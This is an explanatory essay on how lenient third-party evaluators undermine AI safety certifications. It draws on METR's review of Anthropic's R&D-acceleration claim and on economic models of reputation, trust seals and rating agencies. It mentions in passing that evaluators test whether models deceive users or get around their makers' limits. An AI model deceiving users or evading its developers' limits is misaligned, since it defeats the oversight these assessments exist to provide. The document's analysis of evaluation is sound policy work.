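# How a lenient evaluator affects the credibility of AI safety certifications

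## Who assesses AI systems for safety and who relies on the result

Companies that build large AI models test them before and after release. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or gets around the limits its makers set. These developers usually publish the results in a system card, their own account of the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Outside evaluators then examine some of these claims. They include nonprofit research groups, government institutes, consultancies, and accounting and security firms. The relying parties are the customers, investors, insurers, regulators and members of the public who act on an assessment that someone else made.

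People who rely on a safety assessment can seldom repeat the tests, so they have to judge the evaluators who ran them. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, so more people will soon have to make that judgment. Some evaluators may be lenient, passing or praising more than the evidence warrants because of bias, low effort or a narrow scope. This may damage only their own credibility and that of their clients, or it may also damage the credibility of honest developers and strict evaluators.

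### One claim from the developer to the reader

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report, a document similar in purpose to a system card. In it, the company said that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This speedup matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to find the faults in each one.

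Anthropic's staff knew most about the basis for that sentence because they had the benchmark scores, the figures for computing power and headcount, and the records of how employees used AI. The company paid for the analysis and employed the people who did it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, and that the public version gave the verdict without this uncertainty. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

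The private version went to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models.

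In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. According to Brinsa, it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

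METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe the important redactions and say which conclusions rested on them. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who doubt METR's interpretation cannot examine that evidence themselves.

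A hospital choosing a model, or an official deciding whether a developer needs closer supervision, has not paid for METR's work and knows less than anyone earlier in the chain. They can compare Anthropic's sentence with METR's and notice the gap, but they cannot see the interviews or the missing figures. They are also reading in November or later about models as they were in mid-July. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that such conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing the systems. Even so, this claim received far more outside attention than most. Most third-party assessment still relies on public information and products.

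### What each kind of assessment asserts

In a self-assessment, the developer reports its own tests and judgement of the remaining risk. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an auditor then examines. A developer that publishes a card is not claiming that anyone else has examined it. One reason to want an outside examination is that auditors inside a company may go easy on it so that colleagues do not think they are slowing things down, as Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* observes.

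In an outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer measure or analyse the system. Brundage and colleagues distinguish this from verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true, and they use "assessment" for either activity. They define an audit as a rigorous third-party assessment of the developer's claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. Most outside work on AI so far is evaluation. Evaluators report which tests they ran, on which versions of a model, and what they found. They do not assert that the model is safe, because it may be capable of worse behaviour than their tests revealed.

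An outside group named in a system card may not have checked any of the developer's claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. A group hired for the last purpose may only have designed a useful test.

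Attestation is narrower, since someone formally vouches only for a stated fact. Accounting firms do this when they report on a client's security controls under the SOC 2 framework. Developers also attest to facts about themselves that an evaluator cannot establish independently, and the evaluator's conclusion then rests partly on the developer's word. Financial auditors, who have the longest experience of such work, promise only "reasonable assurance", but they have never managed to correct the public belief that a clean opinion rules out fraud.

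In certification, an evaluator declares that a product or organisation meets a published standard, such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The certifier does not assert that the standard is demanding enough or that it covers the reader's particular worry. A developer could deserve its ISO 27001 certificate and still sell a model that gives dangerous chemical advice. There is no settled standard for certifying the safety of the most advanced models. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet even make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. "Certificate" here therefore means any outside statement that a developer or a model meets a standard, including attestations and audit opinions.

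### The evaluators and their working conditions

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes doing this work had only a few hundred full-time employees on advanced AI between them. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had substantially fewer resources. Among the other nonprofits, Transluce emphasises tests that examine a model's internal computations, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. METR has since gained funding to grow, reporting about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

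Assessors get their money from different sources. Governments pay for the public institutes. Donors pay for METR, which also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies but makes heavy use of the companies' free tokens. Brundage and colleagues found that the field as a whole relies on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Commercial firms are paid by their clients. Conventional security auditors have well-established methods for penetration testing, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but much less practice with problems specific to AI, such as protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Larger firms are now entering the field. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion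 in evaluation capacity over five years. It also concedes that independent evaluation has no settled system of funding.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a developer for access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize that access. The field is also small enough for personal ties to matter. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing groups as too close to the leading companies. One lead investigator of a security incident involving OpenAI's agents is married to a man who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation; METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

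At the start of 2026, a typical evaluator sent questions to a model through the developer's interface and studied the answers. This usually lasted no more than a few weeks before release, and often only days, whereas certifiers in aviation take months. Evaluators faced low limits on the number of questions, and developers sometimes updated the model partway through, which spoiled the earlier results. Evaluators almost never saw training data or the model's internal workings. They also sometimes tested versions that differed from the one customers got. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch.

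A few groups have since gained deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. In October Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

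OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months. The groups' roles differ. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked much like contract work. Mowshowitz also judged that OpenAI had fallen short of its chief executive's September pledge of employee-level access, because the company gives each group only the access it thinks that group's task requires.

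Private contracts govern nearly all of these assessments. The developer and evaluator negotiate the scope, the access and the right to publish, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Even the existence of the work can be secret. METR (2026) restricts its most sensitive information, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames even among themselves. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

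When evaluators disclose their terms, small differences matter a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the outset that the reviewers worked from a single document and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed it. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings, but it can still require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently; if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

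### When a certificate carries information

A certificate is informative only to the extent that unsafe systems fail to get it. Suppose that 80 of 100 models are safe and 20 are not, and that buyers cannot tell which. An evaluator who certifies all the safe models and none of the others gives buyers certainty about every certified model. If five unsafe models also get through, 80 of the 85 certified models are safe, or 94%. If all 20 get through, the figure is 80%, exactly what buyers knew before anyone tested anything. In general:

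*odds that a certified system is safe = odds that any system is safe × (share of safe systems certified ÷ share of unsafe systems certified)*

Strictness makes a certificate more credible only if the evaluator fails unsafe models more often than safe ones. If it fails half of each, a model that passes is no more likely to be safe than it was before the test. An evaluator that has never refused a certificate is not necessarily lenient, because developers with unsafe systems may expect to fail and not apply. Without a credible test, these developers have no reason to stay away, and Brundage and colleagues point out that less cautious developers can then make the same claims as responsible ones at lower cost.

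AI evaluators seldom issue a plain pass or fail, and they often don't state their criteria for either. The same reasoning applies to a favourable report, which is informative only if the evaluator would have reported differently on a worse system. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence that METR would. But nobody has yet compared a set of AI safety certificates with how the certified systems later behaved, so both shares in the formula are unknown for every current AI evaluator.

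People disagree about what happens when one evaluator is lenient. Some argue that people who rely on certificates cannot tell evaluators apart, so one lenient evaluator lowers the value of every certificate, including those that strict evaluators issue to safe developers. Others expect evaluators to develop reputations, so that people learn whose certificates to trust. A third group thinks leniency results from the developer's power to choose and pay its own evaluator.

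## The view that one lenient evaluator lowers the value of every certificate

George Akerlof's article *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained how bad products can drive good ones off a market. His main example was used cars. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon (a bad car), but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars find this too low and keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

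In Akerlof's numerical version, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them are willing to sell. The average quality of these cars is *p*/2, so they are worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer on average. Because buyers would pay more than the cars are worth to them at any price, no cars are sold.

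A developer that has spent heavily on safety is in much the same position as someone selling a good used car. If customers cannot tell the developer's model from a careless rival's, the developer gets no return on the money and may stop spending it. An informative certificate can solve this problem, but the worry is that a single lenient evaluator can bring it back, even for developers that have never used that evaluator.

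### Two evaluators under one label

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 are safe and 100 are unsafe. One strict evaluator tests them all and passes 90 of the safe developers and 10 of the unsafe ones. Anyone who sees its certificate can be 90% confident that the holder is safe.

A second evaluator then opens and passes every applicant. Both evaluators describe their clients as "independently audited". This is a shared label, meaning that several evaluators use it and relying parties don't distinguish between them. Suppose the newcomer attracts 40 developers at random, 20 safe and 20 unsafe, and passes them all. The strict evaluator passes 72 of the 80 safe developers it still tests and 8 of the 80 unsafe ones. Safe developers now hold 92 of the 120 certificates, so a developer with the label has a 77% chance of being safe.

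Developers probably wouldn't choose at random, though. A safe developer has a good chance of passing the strict test, while an unsafe one will usually fail it and so has more reason to look for an easier evaluator. Economists call this adverse selection, where the people who take up an offer are worse risks than average. If all 40 of the newcomer's clients are unsafe, the strict evaluator passes 90 safe developers and 6 of the remaining 60 unsafe ones. A certified developer then has a 66% chance of being safe. The lenient evaluator has no more clients than before, so the further drop comes entirely from the change in which developers use it.

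| Clients of the lenient evaluator | Certificates | Safe holders | Chance that a holder is safe, issuer unknown | Same, strict issuer known | Same, lenient issuer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% | – |
| 40 at random | 120 | 92 | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| 40 unsafe | 136 | 90 | 66% | 94% | 0% |

The loss disappears if relying parties can see who issued each certificate and know how each evaluator works. In the last case, the strict evaluator's certificates improve slightly, because 40 unsafe developers went to its lenient rival, and the strict evaluator would have passed four of them by mistake.

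Knowing who issued a certificate is not enough for a reader who knows nothing about the issuer. Six AI companies have agreed to have an external auditor by the end of 2026. If a customer hears only that a developer has one, they can't tell which auditor it is, because the same label applies to all of them. A customer who reads METR's review of Anthropic knows who wrote it, but still needs some idea of how strict METR is.

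### The incentive to damage a shared label

The evaluators themselves would seem to have good reason to protect a label they all use. Suppose, however, that leniency earns an evaluator an extra amount *g*, perhaps from a client that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It costs the label *L* in lost value, and this loss falls equally on the *n* evaluators who use it. The lenient evaluator bears only its own share, so leniency pays whenever

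*g > L/n*

With *L* = 10, *n* = 5 and *g* = 3, the lenient evaluator gains 3 and loses 2, while the other four lose a total of 8 and gain nothing. If all five are lenient for the same reason, each gains 3 and loses 10. With only three evaluators, each one's share of the damage would be 3.3, which is more than the gain from leniency, so adding evaluators can make leniency more tempting. If relying parties knew which evaluator was lenient, that evaluator would lose the full 10.

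Equal shares are a simplification. An evaluator with most of the market would bear most of the loss, so it would have more reason to be strict. Otherwise, the situation is a "tragedy of the commons", Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that people who share a pasture will overgraze it because each keeps the gain from an extra animal and shares the damage with everyone else.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King apply the argument to reputations. Two firms share a reputation commons, which either can damage, when one firm's actions change how outsiders judge the other. They have no commons if outsiders can judge each firm separately. The founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body drew this lesson from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King also found that accidents at one American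 chemical company harmed others.

Honest firms can suffer even when nobody thinks badly of them. The American government could not work out which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. A regulator that loses faith in one AI evaluator could similarly demand extra checks from every evaluator's clients, because it cannot easily tell which evaluators are lenient.

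An industry's reputation may also be what economists call a weak-link public good, whose level depends on the smallest contribution rather than the total. A sea wall, for example, protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch does. European chlorine companies had to act together to restore their reputation after critics accused them of being unsafe. If the public judged the industry by its worst member, the most careful company could have achieved little alone. For certificates, this would be harsher than the averaging in the two-evaluator example, because the label would be worth only as much as the lenient evaluator's own certificates, and the strict evaluator could not compensate by becoming stricter. A well-informed reader ought to average across the evaluators, so the weak link is best treated as the worst case.

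### How suspicion can outlast a lapse

The damage might matter little unless it lasts, and Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal version 1996) shows how it could. The theory applies only when outsiders see part of each member's record, because they would have no use for the group's reputation if they saw all of it, and members would have no reason to behave well for the sake of their own reputations if outsiders saw none.

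In each period of Tirole's model, a principal meets a new agent and decides whether to trust the agent with an important task or only a less sensitive one. Some agents never cheat, some always do, and opportunists cheat when it benefits them. The principal has only a limited chance of learning that an agent has cheated before, and doesn't know how long the agent has been working.

In this model, either widespread honesty or widespread cheating can sustain itself. When most agents are honest, principals trust those with clean records, so opportunists keep theirs clean. When most agents cheat, a clean record may only mean that an agent hasn't been caught, so principals stay wary and opportunists gain nothing by being honest.

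Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes so profitable for one period that everybody does it. Opportunists with a stained record have less to protect and carry on cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but principals cannot distinguish them from older agents whose cheating never came to light, and distrust them for at least *T* periods. *T* is longer when members leave the group slowly. The newcomers will cheat as well if

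*G*(1 + *δ* + … + *δ*<sup>*T*−1</sup>) > *xδ*<sup>*T*</sup>(*B* − *b*)/(1 − *δ*)

Here *G* is the gain from cheating once, *B* − *b* is the value of being trusted in each period, *x* is the chance of exposure, and *δ* is the weight an agent gives to the next period relative to the present one. The left side is what newcomers gain by cheating while nobody trusts them anyway, and the right side is the most they could lose afterwards.

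With *G* = 1, *B* − *b* = 4, *x* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.9, honesty is the better choice in normal times, because cheating gains 1 per period and loses an expected 1.8 in trust. Honesty is still better if the suspicion lasts ten periods, when the gain from cheating is 6.5 and the expected loss is 7.0. At eleven periods the gain is 6.9 and the loss is 6.3, so newcomers cheat. The next newcomers then face the same suspicion and make the same choice, so the group never recovers, even after everyone involved in the original lapse has left. Under a slightly stronger condition, a one-period crackdown also fails, because cheating resumes as soon as it ends.

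Tirole gives this as an example and does not prove that reputations generally fall faster than they recover. If the same held for evaluators, a strict newcomer founded after a scandal would have to do honest work for years before anyone gave it credit. Tirole also considers groups that can monitor and expel their members, as a firm can dismiss a careless worker. The threat of expulsion gives members a reason to behave well even when customers know only the group's name. Evaluators could do the same only if somebody controlled who may use the label.

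### Doubt about the standard itself

A label can lose value even when every evaluator applies its own standard honestly, if those who rely on it don't know how demanding each standard is. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) analyse this problem in *Label Confusion*, mainly for environmental labels. A shopper who sees a low-emission label on a small hybrid car will probably think well of the car, but one who sees the same label on a large sports utility vehicle may start to question the label. They call this the "Groucho effect", after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join a club with standards low enough to admit him.

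In the simplest example, a product's quality and the label's standard are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a buyer initially expects 0.5 for both. Seeing the label raises the buyer's estimate of quality to 0.67 but lowers the estimate of the standard to 0.33. If buyers had known the standard, the label would have raised expected quality to 0.75, averaged across the possible standards. Labeling removes half of buyers' average squared error about quality when they know the standard, but only a third when they don't.

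More labels make the problem worse. Since buyers don't know which labels are hard to get, any one of them shows only that the product met the easiest standard on offer. In the same example, expected quality falls to 0.58 when there are four labels. As more labels are added, expected quality approaches 0.5, which is what buyers assumed before they saw a label. The value of a strict label thus falls towards that of the most lenient one, as in the weak-link account, although no evaluator has broken its own rules. Harbaugh and colleagues mention two similar-looking labels for forest products, FSC and SFI, which buyers could easily confuse. An environmental group controls FSC, and a group with industry backing controls SFI.

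A label's value also depends on who holds it. A firm with a bad reputation can "spoil" a label for others by displaying it, and a respected firm can make it more credible. Respected firms therefore want to avoid the labels that disreputable firms hold, while disreputable firms want to share theirs. As a result, firms may not choose the toughest label they could get, which makes it harder for buyers to learn what each label requires. The model also predicts that labels help least where they are most needed, because when a firm with a bad record improves, its certificate mainly makes people doubt the certifier.

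Harbaugh and colleagues find that a single label avoids much of this problem if everyone expects firms to seek it or the law requires it. When many firms seek the same label, buyers can estimate how hard it is to get from the share of firms that have it. They also limit their claim to markets where buyers are poorly informed, because professional buyers have strong reasons to find out what a standard means. An insurer deciding whether to cover an AI developer is more like a professional buyer, while a member of the public who sees "independently audited" on a website is more like a poorly informed one.

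### What happened with online trust seals

Online trust seals provided a direct test of whether lenient certification attracts bad applicants. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from a certifier such as TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to reassure visitors about privacy and safety. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without these seals among about half a million of the most popular websites.

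Neither visitors nor certifiers could easily see how a site really behaved, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. It checked sites for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites.

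Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal, and a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less for displaying it. The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman allowed for popularity and type of site. It also remained when he compared only sites with web forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

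TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required any change by a member. Its members included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent and delete competitors' programs. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, and only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although the sample is too small for the difference from other sites to be statistically significant. BBBOnLine's programme also stayed small, with 631 certificates in all and a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new applicants.

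TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that each site's trustworthiness had not changed. He explains the decline by arguing that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less reputable sites could then profit from because some visitors were slow to notice the change.

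TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion on the grounds that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one first had to make changes. But a certifier can refuse some applicants and improve the rest while still attracting worse sites than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. For example, a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman, who was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If he is right, TRUSTe was lenient partly because its scope was narrow, and few visitors would have known this.

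Akerlof had suggested guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies for markets with hidden quality. TRUSTe offered no guarantee, and its terms even prohibited users from relying on its certificates. It had a well-known brand, with Microsoft and eBay among its members, but it let less trustworthy sites use the same seal, which diluted the brand's value. Edelman thought government oversight might work, but expected the founders of these schemes to resist it, since they had set up the schemes as an alternative to regulation.

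The study is good evidence that bad applicants seek out lenient certification and can end up holding the same seal as honest ones. It is much weaker evidence that one lenient certifier discredits the others, because Edelman measured how websites behaved, not how much visitors trusted each seal. Hundreds of companies kept renewing their TRUSTe certificates every year, which suggests that visitors still valued the seal even though it should have worried them. In the two-evaluator example, relying parties notice the leniency and adjust at once. Visitors to TRUSTe-certified sites apparently did not, so they were harmed before the seal's reputation was.

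### When a shared name strengthens incentives

*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) shows that evaluators would not always be more careful under their own names, although the condition *g > L/n* seems to imply that they would. Under its own name, a firm that has already proved itself may stop making an effort because it has little to gain from another good result. A firm with a terrible record may give up because one good result would hardly help. When firms share a name, customers are less sure about each one, so its next result matters more.

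In the model, two firms sell a product, and each firm may be competent or incompetent. Only a competent firm can improve its product by paying for extra effort. Customers see how the last two products turned out. They know which firm made each product if the firms have separate names, but see only the group's results if the firms share one.

Suppose that four in five firms are competent, that a competent firm making an effort succeeds nine times in ten, and that nobody else ever succeeds. A firm operating under its own name proves that it is competent with one good result. Its next result cannot change anyone's mind, so it has less reason to try. If two firms share a name, one good result proves only that at least one of them is competent. A second good result makes customers 94% confident that the firm they deal with is competent, while a bad one leaves them 71% confident, so the firm still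 has a reason to make an effort. However, each firm can also rely on the other's future efforts, and this temptation matters more to firms that care about the distant future.

The balance depends on what customers can learn from a single result. In some industries a good result proves competence, because an incompetent firm could not have produced it. A shared name then strengthens incentives if customers believe that most firms are competent and the firms are not too patient. Patience does not matter if competent firms succeed almost every time. In other industries a bad result proves incompetence, because a competent firm that tried would not have failed. A shared name then helps if customers expect most firms to be incompetent and the firms are not too patient. If customers expect most firms to be competent, separate names work better.

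Evaluators could fit either case. Finding a fault that everyone else missed is hard without skill, so it resembles the good result that proves competence. Passing a system that later does serious harm looks more like the bad result that proves incompetence. If people judge evaluators mainly by such failures, and believe that most evaluators are competent, separate names are better under the model.

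Neeman and colleagues weaken the argument from the commons. An evaluator with an excellent reputation might lose little from one lapse, so operating under a separate name may not expose it to the full loss *L* that the simple condition assumes. But the benefit of sharing a name shrinks as more firms join, because each has more partners to rely on. The model also doesn't change the arithmetic of the pooled certificate. If one evaluator passes everyone whatever its incentives, the label still falls from 90% to 77% or 66%. Finally, the model assumes that customers soon see how each product turned out, but nobody has yet compared a set of AI safety certificates with how the certified systems later behaved.

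## The view that reputation separates strict evaluators from lenient ones

When two evaluators share a label, the strict one loses nothing if relying parties know who issued each certificate and how strict that issuer is. Some economists, rating agencies and accountants expect people to learn this in the ordinary course of business. On this view, leniency mainly damages the lenient evaluator. Clients pay for its approval because people believe its reports. If people find out that it passed a bad product, they stop believing it, and clients no longer have a reason to pay. After a scandal, people also value careful reports more, so strict evaluators can charge more.

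Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, have long made this argument. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) reports that when critics accused the agencies of deliberately lax ratings after the subprime mortgage crisis, they replied that laxity would have put their reputation at too much risk. Mandel's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), a defence written for an American think tank, also counts reputation among the strengths of a system in which borrowers pay for their own ratings. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, but finds that some distortion remains because a borrower can buy a rating and keep it private.

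Accountants make the same argument. Philip Laskawy, a former global chairman of Ernst & Young, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because their firm's reputation mattered too much. In *Understanding Enron*, the legal scholar Coffee calls auditors, securities analysts and similar professionals "reputational intermediaries", who pledge their own reputations to vouch for what a company says.

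Writers on AI auditing tend to agree that an opinion's credibility depends on who gives it, but they don't conclude that reputation separates strict evaluators from lenient ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says an opinion is only as credible as the people and evidence behind it, but also wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality review. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from such rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If reputation already worked well, careful auditors would have less to fear from cheaper rivals. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting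 periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an evaluator can earn an extra *g* by inflating one report. Its future profits are worth *V* today, and it loses them all if the inflation comes to light, which has a probability of *d*. An honest evaluator keeps *V*. One that inflates the report can expect *g* + (1 − *d*)*V*. Honesty therefore pays when

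*g < dV*

If an evaluator gains 1 million by inflating a report and would lose future profits worth 10 million if exposed, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 10%. The expected loss from inflating the report is 0.5 million at a 5% chance of exposure and 2 million at 20%.

Exposure usually requires the product to fail visibly and people to connect the failure with the report. If one in five bad products fails visibly and people blame the evaluator for half of those failures, the chance of exposure is 10% for each bad product.

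The threat is weaker if exposure comes later. If the evaluator values each year's profits at 90% of the previous year's, losing 10 million in five years' time is like losing 5.9 million now. The chance of exposure then has to be above 17% for the threat to work, or above 29% if exposure takes ten years.

An evaluator can also lose its reputation only once, however many reports it has inflated. At a 15% chance of exposure, inflating one report gains 1 million and loses an expected 1.5 million. If the evaluator inflates seven, it gains 7 million. The chance that at least one is exposed is 68%, so the expected loss is only 6.8 million. An evaluator that would never inflate a single report might therefore profit from inflating many. The incentive is stronger if bad products tend to fail together, because a second inflated report then adds little risk.

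The gain from leniency and the chance of exposure both change over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, find that rating agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom. High fees then increase the gain from leniency, and exposure is less likely because few borrowers default.

### Why strict evaluators can charge more

A strict evaluator earns the future profits assumed so far only if clients will pay extra for strictness. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) shows why some clients would. In its model, each company needs a loan and hires an auditor to report whether the company is sound. Only some auditors already have a reputation for honesty. An auditor that finds a company unsound can report this or take a bribe to keep quiet. If the company later fails, an investigation reveals the truth, and an auditor that lied has to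 leave the industry.

Suppose a loan is for 100, sound companies repay nine times in ten, and unsound ones repay half the time. Lenders who trust the auditor break even by asking a sound company to repay 111. A disreputable auditor passes everybody. If 60% of its clients are sound, lenders expect repayment 74% of the time and ask each client to repay 135. A company that is almost sure of passing an honest audit would therefore pay up to 24 more for an honest audit than for a disreputable one. Companies with worse prospects choose the disreputable auditor because they may need to bribe it.

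The higher fees also keep the reputable auditors honest. The smallest bribe such an auditor will take equals the chance that the client fails multiplied by the value of the auditor's future fees, which restates the honesty condition. McLennan and Park stress that these auditors behave honestly because they have more to lose, not because they are more honest by nature.

A scandal can strengthen this effect. If lenders trust both kinds of auditor equally, no company has a reason to pay extra for the honest one. Once lenders learn from a scandal which auditor passes everybody, they charge its clients more for loans, which gives the financially sound clients a reason to leave.

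But the model also implies that reputation can keep only a limited number of auditors honest. As more auditors become reputable, they have to attract clients who are less sure of passing and will pay less for an honest audit, so the extra fee eventually falls. Beyond a certain number of reputable auditors, it is too small to be worth protecting, and they start taking bribes too. Rules that make auditors more independent raise this limit but do not remove it. McLennan and Park also assume that a disreputable auditor can never become reputable, even by refusing every bribe. This assumption fits an industry with a few long-established firms better than a new one such as AI evaluation, where people have not yet decided whom to trust.

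### Building a reputation and spending it

Mathis and colleagues tested the rating agencies' defence with a model. It has a single agency, and investors do not know whether the agency is committed to honesty or will inflate a rating when that is profitable. The agency's reputation is the probability investors assign to its being committed to honesty. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) describes how such an agency can alternate between honesty, to build its reputation, and lying, to exploit it.

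An opportunistic agency may begin by refusing bad products, and start passing them once investors trust it. Suppose that half of all products are bad, that a committed agency refuses all of these, and that an opportunist refuses only half of them. If investors start out 50% sure that the agency is committed, seeing it refuse a bad product makes them 67% sure. If they start at 95%, the same refusal takes them only to 97%, so the agency gains less from honesty. A good rating, however, is worth more to the product's seller when investors trust the agency. It makes them 80% confident in the product when the agency's reputation is 50%, and 98% confident when its reputation is 95%.

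The agency also has more to lose, so the outcome depends on where its income comes from. Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from business other than rating complex products, whose ratings it might inflate. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is always lax with some probability, and it inflates ratings with certainty once its reputation is good enough.

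Some simplified arithmetic, which is not taken from their model, makes the point about income clearer. An agency rates one complex product a year and earns a fee only if it passes the product. Half of these products are bad. If the agency's average income when honest is 1 a year, and complex products supply a share *s* of it, the fee for passing one product is 2*s*. Future income is worth 9 if each year counts for 90% of the one before. Honesty then pays when

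2*s* < 9*d*

Complex products must supply less than 45% of the agency's income if the chance of exposure is 10%, and less than 22.5% if it is 5%.

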